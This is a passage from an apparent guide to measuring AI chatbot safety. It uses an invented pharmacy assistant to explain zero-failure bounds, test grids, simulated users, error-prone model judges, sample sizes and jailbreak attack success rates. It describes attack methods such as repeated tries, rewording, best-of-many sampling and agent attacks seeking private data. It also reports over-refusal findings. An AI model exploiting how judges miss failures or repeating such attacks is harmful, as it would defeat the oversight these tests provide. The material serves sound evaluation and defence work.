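For n = 12, the formula gives an upper limit of 22.1%. If the true failure rate were any higher, twelve passes in a row would occur less than 5% of the time, which is what "95% confidence" means here. Among the invented pharmacy's 200 serious-risk conversations a month, a failure rate of 22% would leave 44 people without the pharmacist they needed. To establish a stricter limit p, the staff need at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) passes in a row, where ln is the natural logarithm.

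| Passes in a row, no failures | Highest failure rate still open, at 95% confidence | Chance that a failure occurring 1% of the time would have shown up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1% |
| 12 | 22% | 11% |
| 59 | 5% | 45% |
| 299 | 1% | 95% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | More than 99.9% |

Managers often ask whether a dozen tries would have revealed a problem if there was one. If a failure occurs 1% of the time, a dozen tries would miss it 89% of the time, as the last column shows.

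Large samples are hard to collect when cases are rare. To bound the rate at 1%, the pharmacy would need more than a month's worth of serious-risk conversations, and to bound it at 0.1%, about fifteen months' worth. It can write artificial conversations instead, but then the bound applies only to the artificial set.

Doctors faced this problem earlier. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) examined published reports on keyhole surgery, none of which recorded a major blood-vessel injury that cost a patient a limb or their life. They applied the rule of three, which approximates the upper 95% confidence limit on the risk as 3/n when n, the number of operations, is above about 30. Depending on the report, that limit ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100. They called it premature, or even irresponsible, to recommend an operation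 as the method of choice based on a single series.

The bound is an upper limit, and treating it as an estimate can make people too pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that pessimism compounds when people combine several such limits, and that using them to compare options can produce incoherent results. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* also objects to using the limit in later decisions, and recommends using the whole range of plausible rates and whatever was known beforehand. The pharmacy should therefore not hire enough pharmacists to handle 44 missed customers a month. It also should not prefer a gate with 299 passes to one with 12 merely because the first has a lower limit, since the second may just have had less testing.

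Kaur compares how much a clean result and a single failure should each change an evaluator's mind, and the same calculation works for a dozen runs. Suppose the assistant fails either 1% or 0.5% of the time. Twelve clean runs are 0.94 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so they barely change the odds. Exactly one failure in twelve runs is 1.9 times as likely at the higher rate, which nearly doubles the odds that the assistant has the higher failure rate. With twelve runs, a single failure is the more informative result as long as the higher rate is below about 6%. In large tests of common failures, a clean result is more informative. At a 1% rate and 520 prompts, Kaur finds that it provides about 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. Walkthroughs are small and serious failures are usually rare, so the staff should expect to learn more from a scenario that fails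 than from one that passes.

### Comparisons, attackers and users

Two assistants that both escalate the despairing customer 90% of the time would differ by two or more successes in about a quarter of comparisons with ten runs each, so a rival's ten out of ten may not be a good reason for the pharmacy to switch. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the observed result, which only describes one set of trials, from the claim that one system is safer, which is an inference about untried cases. More runs would reduce the effect of chance, but the staff would still be comparing the two assistants on one conversation.

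A scripted customer is also a poor stand-in for an attacker, who reads each refusal, changes the wording and tries again. Red teams, groups of people who search a system for weaknesses, come closer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists their ability to adapt to the system in front of them as an advantage. It also warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, because the outcome can depend heavily on who is in the team, what instructions they have and how many rounds they get. By Kaur's way of counting, an expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial. If that trial finds no weakness, the formula above shows that a new campaign's chance of success could still be as high as 95%.

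The walkthrough also doesn't measure the burden on users, because the staff wrote the users' replies in advance. In the child version, the parent always answers the question about weight. The staff can count the extra turn this adds, but not the parents who would have closed the window and guessed.

### Whether scenarios can be enough alone

The best argument for still relying on scenarios is that they can help explain why a gate fails. Flyvbjerg argues that understanding why a problem occurs is often more important than knowing how frequently it does, and that a typical case is seldom the most informative. An investigator can instead choose a critical case, whose result carries over to others. A clinic that wanted to know whether organic solvents damage workers' brains studied a single workplace that followed all the safety rules, because damage there would make damage likely at less careful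 firms too. The pharmacy could do the same by making the despair in its scenario as explicit as possible, since an assistant that misses a plain statement of suicidal intent will probably miss a hint.

The reasoning is less reliable when the assistant passes a hard case. Staff can conclude that it will pass easier ones only if they know which cases are easy for it, and their own sense of difficulty may be a bad guide. The input filter that Cognetti and Krishnamachari tested blocked "What is suicide?", a question few people would find hard to classify. Flyvbjerg admits to a similar misjudgement in a study of urban planning. He chose the Danish city of Aalborg as a critical case and found halfway through that it was an extreme one, because local business interests were unusually strong there.

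Flyvbjerg also answers the charge that a case study merely confirms what its writer already believed. He reports that researchers who carry out detailed studies typically have to abandon some of their assumptions because of what they find. This is a good defence of fieldwork, in which the people under study do things the researcher did not expect. It does not cover a desk walkthrough, whose writer supplies both the customer's words and the gate's reactions. It partly covers an executed walkthrough, in which only the assistant's replies can surprise the staff.

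Another defence of walkthroughs is that new kinds of system have no test set yet. By Hevner and colleagues' standard, novelty doesn't justify relying on a walkthrough where other tests are feasible, and for the pharmacy's assistant they nearly always are. The handover to a person is an exception, because nobody should put suicidal customers through a trial handover to see whether they stay on the line. Before launch, the pharmacy may have little evidence about that step beyond a detailed scenario and clinicians' judgement, but it can still test every step before the handover.

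Rare, grave failures are the hardest to evaluate. Kaur calculates that a clean result on 100,000 prompts stops being useful for failures rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000. Below that rate, it less than doubles the odds that the system has the lower of two failure rates, one half the other. Kaur concludes that evaluators should stop asking for larger test sets in such categories and look for other kinds of evidence. A handful of clean scenarios would be weaker evidence than the test set, so this conclusion does not justify substituting them. Kaur recommends a procedure that separates safe systems from unsafe ones. In an illustrative calculation, an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a system, the odds that the system is acceptable rise ninefold, as much as they would after about 4,400 clean prompts at a failure rate of 0.1%.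 A campaign that succeeds equally often against both kinds of system provides no evidence about which kind is being tested, however high its success rate.

To learn how well a procedure separates the two, evaluators need to try it on a system they know is faulty. The pharmacy has one in the unrepaired gate, which failed the despair version twice in ten runs. If the repair had changed nothing and the true failure rate on that message was 20%, all ten reruns would still pass 11% of the time. With fourteen reruns, the chance of that would fall below 5%.

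Chouldechova and colleagues note that red teaming began as a way to collect qualitative information about weaknesses and effective attacks, and only later became a source of success rates. A single walkthrough can still serve that original purpose. If one transcript shows the assistant giving a despairing customer the maximum dose, that is reason enough to hold the gate back until someone repairs it. Good transcripts chosen by the people who built the gate don't justify releasing it, however many there are.

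## Choosing test cases, judges and sample sizes

Forty transcripts of one painkiller question showed the invented pharmacy's staff how their gate can fail. To measure how often it fails, they need far more conversations, a selection rule that an outsider could follow, and a judge, which is the person, rule or model that classifies each response as a success, a refusal or a failure. A poor choice of cases or judge can change a measured rate more than a real repair to the gate would.

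### A grid of cases

The four versions of the painkiller question share one request and differ by one fact each. The staff can extend this idea into a grid of requests (the maximum dose, a missed dose, two medicines taken together, opening hours), users (a healthy adult, a parent, a pregnant woman, someone in despair) and contexts (a first message, a message after a refusal, a message at two in the morning). Ten requests, eight users and five contexts make 400 cells, and an empty cell is a combination that nobody has tested.

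When test cases combine user attributes, testers need to remove the impossible combinations without losing the unusual ones. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests chatbots that act as friends or partners. It describes users by 23 attributes, such as age and level of distress. The researchers had a model keep only the attributes relevant to each of 13 kinds of harm, which left 39,000 combinations. The model then removed contradictions, such as a married schoolchild, but kept people who were merely unusual or vulnerable. From the remaining 20,725 combinations, the researchers drew 100 at random for each kind of harm. The random draw is worth copying because it stops testers from favouring users whom the chatbot handles well.

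Each cell needs several wordings, because a test with only one measures the sentence as much as the request. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports this problem in a study of English, Chinese and mixtures of the two. A language model can produce the variants with little effort, but it may refuse to write some of the harmful ones. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini to adapt test questions to other countries by changing names, places and currencies. It did this for requests for advice but often refused for requests about violence, so the researchers wrote those by hand. A pharmacy that relied on a model would have the fewest variants for its harmful requests.

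In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) built MS-XSB, a benchmark of 30 scenarios, including games, translation tasks and an ethics course, with 20 prompts in each. Every prompt is safe within its scenario and often unsafe outside it, so a gate that checks only the latest message will refuse things it should answer. The researchers gave each model the scenario and the first prompt, then each later prompt with up to four of the model's own most recent replies. They sorted the replies by hand into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. DeepSeek-R1 complied fully more than 60% of the time on average, while Qwen2-VL refused about 70% of the time. Newer models have replaced both, so the benchmark's design is now more useful than these scores.

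As Yuan and colleagues describe the benchmark, it supplies the scenario's text only at the first turn. By the twentieth, the model has only its replies from turns 16 to 19 and the new prompt. If those replies don't make it obvious that the conversation is a game, a refusal may be reasonable, but the benchmark will still count it as an error. The pharmacy should avoid this flaw by giving the model exactly the history that the live assistant would have.

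The same researchers' single-message benchmark, XSB, contains matched pairs. For several types of prompt, they changed a safe request as little as possible to make it unsafe, so that strangling a tangle of Christmas lights became strangling a person. A gate that refuses both or answers both is ignoring the object of the verb. The pharmacy could pair a customer who fears that someone has drugged their drink with one who means to drug somebody else's, and keep the remaining words the same. It could count the pair as passed only if the assistant handles both correctly, so that an assistant that refuses everything or answers everything would fail.

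### Scripted users and simulated users

Many of a gate's decisions come after the first message. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight model configurations with eight scripts, in 384 conversations. In each script, a user asks for harmless help, such as debugging code, and becomes more abusive over five turns. No assistant announced an unconditional end to its help in the first three turns, so a single-message test would have missed this behaviour. Such announcements came in four conversations at the fourth turn and in 62 at the fifth.

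A script gives every system the same user messages, so a difference in results must come from the systems or from chance. But the messages don't adapt to what the assistant says. In the four conversations where the assistant had ended its help at turn four, the script still sent the fifth message. The pharmacy's child script has no reply for an assistant that asks about age. Writing a fact sheet for each user, with a fixed reply for every fact on it, partly solves this problem.

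A simulated user, a second language model that plays the customer, can respond to anything, but the choice of simulator affects the results. Liao and colleagues ran the same 130 cases on three chatbots with four different simulators. The share of conversations judged unsafe was 5.1% when GPT-4o mini played the user and 18.7% when Gemini 3.8 Flash did. They kept Gemini as the simulator because it exposed the most failures. That is sensible for finding faults, but it makes the resulting rate a poor estimate of what ordinary users would meet. The ranking of chatbots also changed with the simulator, although the counts were tiny. GPT-5.6 Luna had four unsafe conversations to Gemini 3.8 Flash's nine with one simulator, and nine to eight with another.

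In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks from an existing airline and retail customer-service test that normally uses a simulator. They then scored 31 simulators out of 100 on how closely they resembled the people in style, information sharing, requests for clarification, reactions to mistakes, task success and ratings of the service. The best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. The simulators were too cooperative and too alike, and they seldom sounded unsure. When the agent made an error, they quietly changed course, whereas people objected. Agents therefore succeeded more often with simulated customers than with human ones. The participants were paid to act out written instructions, so real customers might differ from the simulators even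 more.

Simulators tend to give all their information at the start, which is their most damaging flaw for testing a safety gate. If a simulated parent gives the child's weight in the first message, the test can't show whether the assistant would have asked for it. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulators also imitate some groups less accurately than others. In its study of people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, simulators were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, and the choice of simulator alone changed an agent's success rate by up to 9 points. The pharmacy is better off comparing two versions of its gate with scripts and using simulators only to look for new failures.

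### Cases from real traffic

Unlike written cases, real conversations have a natural base rate. A simple random sample of 1,000 from the invented pharmacy's month would contain about 950 ordinary conversations, 40 ambiguous ones, 8 harmful ones and 2 from customers at serious risk. That is enough to measure false refusals fairly well, but it includes too few customers at serious risk to measure missed escalations with any precision. The usual solution is to sample each kind separately and then weight the results by how common each kind is.

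Weighting can change the error rate a great deal. Suppose the staff test 1,000 ordinary, 400 ambiguous, 400 harmful and 200 serious-risk conversations, and the gate chooses wrongly in 2%, 30%, 10% and 5% of them. Without weights, the error rate is 190 in 2,000, or 9.5%. Weighted by the monthly numbers, it is 0.95 × 2% + 0.04 × 30% + 0.008 × 10% + 0.002 × 5%, or about 3.2%. A supplier could quote either figure, but only the weighted one describes the customers' experience rather than the test set.

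The staff need a way to collect rare cases that does not depend on the gate, such as having pharmacists read unflagged conversations or checking customers' later complaints. If they collect only conversations that the gate flagged, the sample will leave out every case it missed, and the gate will seem to have missed none.

Real conversations can also expose a test that is too easy. Liao and colleagues trained a guard model, which checks a chatbot's replies, on failures from their invented conversations. On invented conversations held back from training, the guard's F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe replies it catches with the share of its alarms that are right, was 77 out of 100. The score fell to 42 and 59 on two collections of real conversations. A different mix of safe and unsafe cases can cause part of such a drop, because F1 tends to rise when unsafe cases are more common.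 That cannot explain the 59, since 78% of the conversations in that collection were unsafe, compared with 62% of the invented ones.

Traffic also determines which kinds of harm can sensibly be compared. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a gap between two risk areas, such as adult content and hate speech, may only mean that one set of prompts was harder. If both sets come from real use, the gap at least reflects how the system behaves for its users. Chouldechova and colleagues also warn that a benchmark stops measuring anything useful once its text enters the system's training data. The pharmacy should therefore keep part of its test set private, including from the people who adjust the gate.

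### Whether the cases match their labels

A test set has content validity when its items fairly represent what the test claims to cover. Chouldechova and colleagues checked this for a published collection of 160 "harmful" prompts written to break the usage policies of large AI companies. They compared the ten prompts about political activities with the wording of OpenAI's policy at the time, which forbade political campaigning and materials aimed at specific demographic groups. They found that complying would clearly break the policy for one prompt, would clearly not break it for two, and was borderline for seven.

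Most of the faults came from phrasing. Many prompts asked whether the model could do something, and a model can truthfully say yes without doing it. One asked for help producing many social media posts for a campaign, and Llama 3 asked for more information, which breaks no rule. Another asked for campaign materials for various demographic groups but left out the word "political", and the model took it to be about marketing. The collection's reported attack success rate in this category was over 80%, despite OpenAI's explicit ban. A chatbot that answered all ten prompts politely would have scored 100% while clearly breaking the policy once.

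The seven "borderline" verdicts depend on whether general advice to a campaigner counts as "facilitating" a campaign. Other readers might classify a few prompts differently, though hardly enough to support the 80% figure. MS-XSB has a similar weakness. It labels a question about whether society should allow gene editing for intelligence as unsafe outside its ethics-course scenario, but many people would consider that an ordinary question in any setting. The MS-XSB paper acknowledges that some of the philosophical prompts were hard to classify.

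The pharmacy can check its own test set with little effort. Two pharmacists independently label every case against the written policy, before anyone runs the assistant, as with the scenarios. If they disagree on a case, the staff either rewrite it or report it separately. A medicines assistant is meant to answer questions like "Which painkillers are dangerous together?", even though they may sound alarming. If a developer labelled that question as harmful, the test would count a false refusal as correct.

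### What a judge's errors do to a rate

Even with good cases, a test reports what the judge decided. Let α be the true failure rate, the share of responses that really are failures under the written definition. The judge's true positive rate, TPR, is the share of real failures that it labels as failures. Its false positive rate, FPR, is the share of acceptable responses that it labels as failures by mistake. Observed failures are the real ones it catches plus the acceptable responses it wrongly flags, so on average

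E(observed) = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues show how two equally safe systems can appear different. Both systems fail 50% of the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if the judge has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.3 on the first system's replies, and rates of 0.76 and 0.16 on the second's. Its errors are mostly false alarms on the first system and mostly missed failures on the second, a difference that the accuracy figure doesn't show.

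Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study of attacks on two Claude models in which a rule-based judge found a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge found 64% and 36%, so Haiku looked safer than Sonnet under the first judge but less safe under the second.

If the staff know the judge's two error rates, they can solve the equation for α:

α = (observed − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

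Epidemiologists have long used this correction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It works only when TPR is greater than FPR (*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, 2026), because otherwise the judge does no better than guessing.

Rare failures cause the most trouble. The table shows the formula's results for a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.03, rates that most people would consider good.

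| True failure rate | Observed rate | Share of flagged responses that are real failures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46.5% | 97% |
| 10% | 11.7% | 77% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 23% |
| 0.1% | 3.1% | 3% |

A gate that fails 1% of the time appears to fail 3.9% of the time. A repair that cut the true rate to 0.1% would lower the measured rate only to 3.1%, and the staff might conclude that the repair had hardly worked.

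The correction recovers the 1% exactly, since (3.87 − 3) / (90 − 3) = 1%, but only if the error rates are exact. Suppose the staff estimated the FPR from 300 acceptable replies, of which the judge wrongly flagged 9. The true FPR could then plausibly lie anywhere from 1.6% to 5.6%. The corrected failure rate would be 2.6% at the lower end and negative, which is impossible, at the upper end. When failures are rare, having a person read every flagged reply is more reliable. The judge would flag about 387 of 10,000 replies, 90 of them real failures, and reading a sample of the unflagged replies would give an idea of how many it missed.

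The correction can also make estimates worse. The formula divides by TPR − FPR, known as Youden's J, so a smaller J magnifies any mistake in the error rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a test in which two models answered biology exam questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, so error rates that suited one model were badly wrong for the other. The test used exam answers rather than safety decisions, but the same danger exists in Chouldechova and colleagues' example.

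Fiedler got better results from a method that starts with human labels on a sample of the tested system's own replies and uses the judge only to adjust them:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all replies − judge's rate in the sample).

Suppose pharmacists read 500 replies and find failures in 1.2% of them, while the judge flags 4.4% of the same 500 and 3.9% of the full set. The sample was probably a little harder than the rest, so the estimate should come down slightly. The reduction is the difference between the judge's two rates multiplied by a weight λ, which depends on how good the judge is. Here λ would be about 0.23, which gives an estimate of 1.1%. If the judge is useless, λ is zero and the estimate stays at the pharmacists' 1.2%. In the biology test, this method put the right model ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 4.8.

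Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's error rates with their uncertainty, stating whether the results are corrected, and measuring the judge separately on each system. The pharmacy should treat two versions of its gate as two systems, because a fix that changes how the assistant writes may also change how often the judge misjudges its replies.

### How far judges agree

Raw agreement, the share of cases on which two judges give the same label, flatters them when one label dominates. Two judges who each called 95% of replies safe at random would agree 90.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

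κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The statistic κ is 1 for perfect agreement between judges and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure for larger groups of judges. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, two model judges agreed on 95.2% of labels for unsafe compliance, but κ was only 0.67.

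For a pharmacy, the most worrying result is from Vishnubhotla and colleagues, who had six language models judge replies to two groups of requests. On requests about violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects, the six agreed on whether a reply was safe 92% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.60. On requests for advice in regulated fields or for automated decisions, such as whom to hire, raw agreement was 74% and alpha was −0.04, no better than chance. The low alpha reflected a real dispute, although alpha can also be misleadingly low when nearly all labels are the same. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of these replies unsafe on the ground that a language model should not give such advice at all, while the others mostly accepted them. Adding more judges cannot settle a disagreement about policy, so someone has to write down whether the assistant may give dosing advice and put that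 rule in the judge's instructions.

The researchers also read one judge's verdicts by hand and found it better at recognising suitable content than at noticing what was missing, such as a warning. Premature answers have this kind of fault because they leave out a question the chatbot should have asked first. The pharmacy's staff would do better to ask the judge "Does the reply ask for the child's weight before it gives a figure?" than "Is this reply safe?"

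Judges do best on features visible in the text. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026), three other judges matched the main one on 94% to 95% of labels for refusal, but on 85% to 91% of labels for compliance with harmful requests. *PsychoSafe* (2026) reports high agreement between models and people on whether a reply refuses, and lower agreement on whether it is relevant or psychologically sound. Guey and colleagues' judges agreed well with human coders on unconditional ends to the conversation (an F1 of 0.84), but less well on vaguer kinds of withdrawal (0.64 to 0.68). The human coders also agreed less with each other on the vaguer category, so part of the difficulty lies in the definition.

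People find many replies hard to classify too. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters labelled 240 responses and then settled their differences, and only 132 ended up as clearly safe or clearly harmful. GPT-4o matched the human label on 103 of those, or 78%. Agreement would be higher on a typical sample, because this one deliberately included many responses on which automatic judges had disagreed. Using fewer labels can improve agreement. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that two judges agreed much more on borderline replies when they had two categories instead of three. The pharmacy could also use fewer labels, but it would lose the distinctions it set out to measure, such as the one between a refusal and a clarifying question.

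Published agreement figures also depend heavily on which replies the researchers chose. *Chain of Risk* (2026) reports a κ of 0.74 between model judges and people on 80 final responses, as good as the agreement among the people themselves. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four older safety judges with 6,642 human labels and found them on average only slightly better than chance. The second study used replies that chatbots had produced under attack, and people labelled only those that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. That removed the plain refusals, which any judge gets right. The low accuracy is therefore a reason for caution about judges on hard cases, but weak evidence of how they perform on a whole test set. The study also proposes using a subset of requests that judges handle consistently. This makes results steadier, but a pharmacy that did it would drop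 the cases its gate is most likely to get wrong.

A judge can agree well with people overall but poorly on one system's conversations. Liao and colleagues found that GPT-4o's verdicts matched human ones with a κ of 0.78 overall, but 1.00 on conversations with GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.11 on those with Gemini 3.8 Flash. People had found only about six unsafe conversations among the 130 or so with Gemini, so a few labels determined that κ. However, a good gate will always leave very few failures for the judge to find.

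A majority vote does not guarantee reliable labels either. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), three small open models judged about 280,000 responses and were unanimous on only 22% of them. Three judges picking at random between two labels would be unanimous 25% of the time.

Judges can disagree about individual replies without changing the overall rate much, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* reports that the measured rate of compliance with harmful requests stayed between 1.96% and 2.82% across four judges. That range is narrow enough to show whether the rate is nearer 2% or 20%. But for a team trying to tell 2% from 3%, the choice of judge would shift the measured rate by almost as much as the difference they were trying to detect.

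### How many cases

Suppose the invented assistant refuses 20 of 1,000 ordinary requests. The false refusal rate in the sample is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.3% to 3.1%. If a second version refuses 30 of 1,000, its interval is 2.1% to 4.3%. The intervals overlap, and the staff can't tell whether the second version is worse or just had an unlucky sample. These are Wilson intervals, which Guey and colleagues also used. Unlike intervals from the simple "plus or minus" formula, they never go below zero, and they keep a sensible width when a test finds no failures.

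To plan a comparison, the staff first decide how large a difference they need to detect. If the two true rates are p₁ and p₂, each version needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent cases. The constant 7.85 corresponds to two conventions. A 5% significance level means that if the versions were equally good, the test would report a difference 5% of the time. Power of 80% means that if the difference is real, the test will find it 80% of the time.

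| True rates to tell apart | Cases needed per version |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | About 200 |
| 2% and 4% | About 1,100 |
| 2% and 3% | About 3,800 |
| 2% and 2.5% | About 13,800 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many cases. Each percentage point represents 950 customers a month, so the pharmacy would want to detect an increase from 2% to 3%.

The formula assumes the judge is perfect. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.03, true rates of 2% and 3% would appear as 4.7% and 5.6%. Because the gap is smaller and the noise is larger, each version needs about 10,200 cases, even if the judge's error rates are known exactly and are the same for both versions. Checking the flagged refusals by hand may well cost less than running the extra cases.

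The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, and repeated runs of one prompt are not. In an experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues, a model answered each of 100 harmful prompts 49 times at each of many settings. At low temperatures, a large number of the prompts had practically no chance of getting a harmful answer, and further runs of such a prompt add almost nothing. Statisticians express the loss as

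effective number of cases = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the total number of replies, m is the number of runs per prompt, and ρ measures how alike the runs of one prompt are, from 0 for no more alike than any two replies to 1 for identical. If the pharmacy ran one prompt from each of its 400 cells ten times, it would have 4,000 replies, apparently enough to tell 2% from 3%. With ρ at 0.8 they would be worth about 490 independent cases. Ten wordings per cell, each run once, would cost the same and be worth more, though wordings of the same request are also somewhat alike.

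Results are also grouped by script. Guey and colleagues ran 48 conversations per model, using eight scripts in two languages, three times each. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended 24 of the 48. When the researchers left out each script in turn, its rate of ending conversations ranged from 45.2% to 57.1%, which implies that it ended five of the six conversations from one script and none of the six from another. An interval that treats all 48 conversations as independent is therefore too narrow. The 600 prompts of MS-XSB likewise come from only 30 scenarios.

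A cluster bootstrap gives a more realistic interval. The computer draws whole groups at random, with replacement, until it has as many groups as the original test, then recalculates the rate. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this method in a study of scientific peer review, drawing 82 papers at a time with all their reviews. In the same 10,000 rounds, it also varied the judge's error rates to account for uncertainty in them. The pharmacy would draw prompts together with all their runs, or scenarios together with all their prompts.

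Running both versions on the same cases can save a lot of work, because only the cases on which they differ show which is better. Guey and colleagues compared two models over 48 matched conversations. GPT-5.6 Sol alone ended the conversation in 15, and Claude Fable 5 alone ended it in none. If the two were equally likely to end a conversation, a split this lopsided would occur about 6 times in 100,000. The evidence is weaker than this figure suggests, because the researchers chose the test after seeing the results and the 15 conversations came from a few scripts. To tell the pharmacy's 2% and 3% refusal rates apart, about 800 shared cases would be enough if the new version refused everything the old one did plus another 1% of cases. If it refused 2% of cases that the old one accepted and accepted 1% that the old one refused, about 2,400 would be needed.

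There are enough ordinary requests for any of these designs. With a full month's 200 serious-risk conversations for each version, the pharmacy could distinguish a missed-escalation rate of 10% from one of 20%, but would probably overlook any smaller difference.

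## Measuring attack success

Some people respond to a refusal by rewording their harmful request, repeating it or working towards it over several messages. A test that sends each request once therefore misses many of the attempts a gate has to block. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get an answer that a chatbot would otherwise refuse to give, and the attack success rate is the usual measure of how often jailbreaks work.

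### A share of goals

The attack success rate is the share of harmful goals for which a judge decides that at least one attempt got a disallowed answer. A goal is what the attacker wants, such as a forged prescription, and an attacker may send many messages in pursuit of one goal. Chouldechova and colleagues call the term misleading, because it suggests a share of attacks. If testers allow up to k tries per goal,

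attack success rate = (goals with at least one success in k tries) / (goals tested).

Suppose the invented pharmacy's staff try each of 100 harmful goals ten times, and the judge finds 50 disallowed answers among the 1,000 replies. Then 5% of the replies are disallowed, but the attack success rate depends on how those 50 are spread across the goals. It is 5% if five goals succeeded on every try and 50% if 50 goals succeeded once each.

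Some publications also use "attack success rate" for the share of replies that are unsafe. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, put 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first plainly and then rewritten with eleven kinds of attack. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Both figures are shares of replies, so someone who tried all eleven attacks on one request would probably succeed more often than 18.65% of the time.

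Chouldechova and colleagues recommend writing down a threat model before testing, including the goals, what the attacker knows and may do, and the criteria for success. Changing any of these can change the attack success rate even if the chatbot stays the same.

The attacker's goal alone can make a large difference to the success rate. *CONVERSE* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) tested seven models as personal assistants dealing with another company's software agent. Over several turns, the agent tried either to extract private information or to make the assistant do something its user had not authorised. Depending on the model, the privacy attacks succeeded in 37% to 88% of cases and the unauthorised-action attacks in 2% to 60%. Since 611 of the 864 attacks concerned privacy, a single overall rate would mostly reflect the privacy attacks. The pharmacy should likewise report separate rates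 for forged prescriptions and attempts to drug someone.

### The effect of more tries

The formula for a run of clean results also works for an attacker's tries. If each try succeeds with probability p, k independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p at 5%, one of ten tries succeeds 40% of the time, although no single try has become more effective.

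| Chance per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 392 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 98% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% | More than 99.9% |

The formula applies to a single goal. When goals differ in difficulty, the success rate across the whole set is lower than the formula gives for the average chance per try, because extra tries add nothing for goals that always succeed or never do. In the pharmacy's test, where 5% of all replies were bad, ten tries would succeed for about 40% of the goals if all were equally hard. If half the goals had a 10% chance per try and the other half had none, ten tries would succeed for about 33%. An attacker who learns from each refusal can succeed more often than the formula predicts, because later tries become more likely to work.

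Repeating a request can also uncover failures that a single try misses. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. With one reply per request, none succeeded. With 100 replies per request at an ordinary temperature, the strictest of their three automatic judges found at least one success for 50% of the requests, while a researcher's informal reading put the figure at about 42%. If all 50 requests were equally vulnerable, a 0.7% chance of success per try would produce the 50% figure. A test with one try per request would then find no successes about 70% of the time.

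Nguyen and colleagues do not settle whether the successes they report are real lapses or partly garbled replies that the judge wrongly flagged. When testers take the best of 100 replies, the judge has 100 chances to raise a false alarm, so they need to check its errors over the whole procedure as well as on single replies.

### The best of 392 against a single reply

Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison of two attack methods on Llama 2 13B. The first method scored 0.89 and the second 0.31, and the original study concluded that the first was more effective. For each goal, however, the first method collected 392 replies, eight at each of 49 model settings. A scoring program picked the most promising reply, and the judge evaluated only that one. The second method improved the prompt and then collected a single reply.

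As the table above shows, a method that works on 1% of tries would score 98% if given 392 of them. Chouldechova and colleagues compare the mistake to judging one medical treatment by two-year survival and another by three-year survival. The second method had produced 500 successive versions of each prompt, so a fairer test would have given it 392 tries too, each with a different version. The published figures don't show which method would have won under that test.

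They also checked whether the 49 settings themselves mattered, using their experiment with 49 replies to each prompt at every setting. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 0.2 at nearly every setting, but the best-of-49 rate climbed as the settings allowed more randomness. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many prompts but raised it from almost nothing to a little for many others. This left the average nearly unchanged but let many more prompts succeed at least once in 49 tries.

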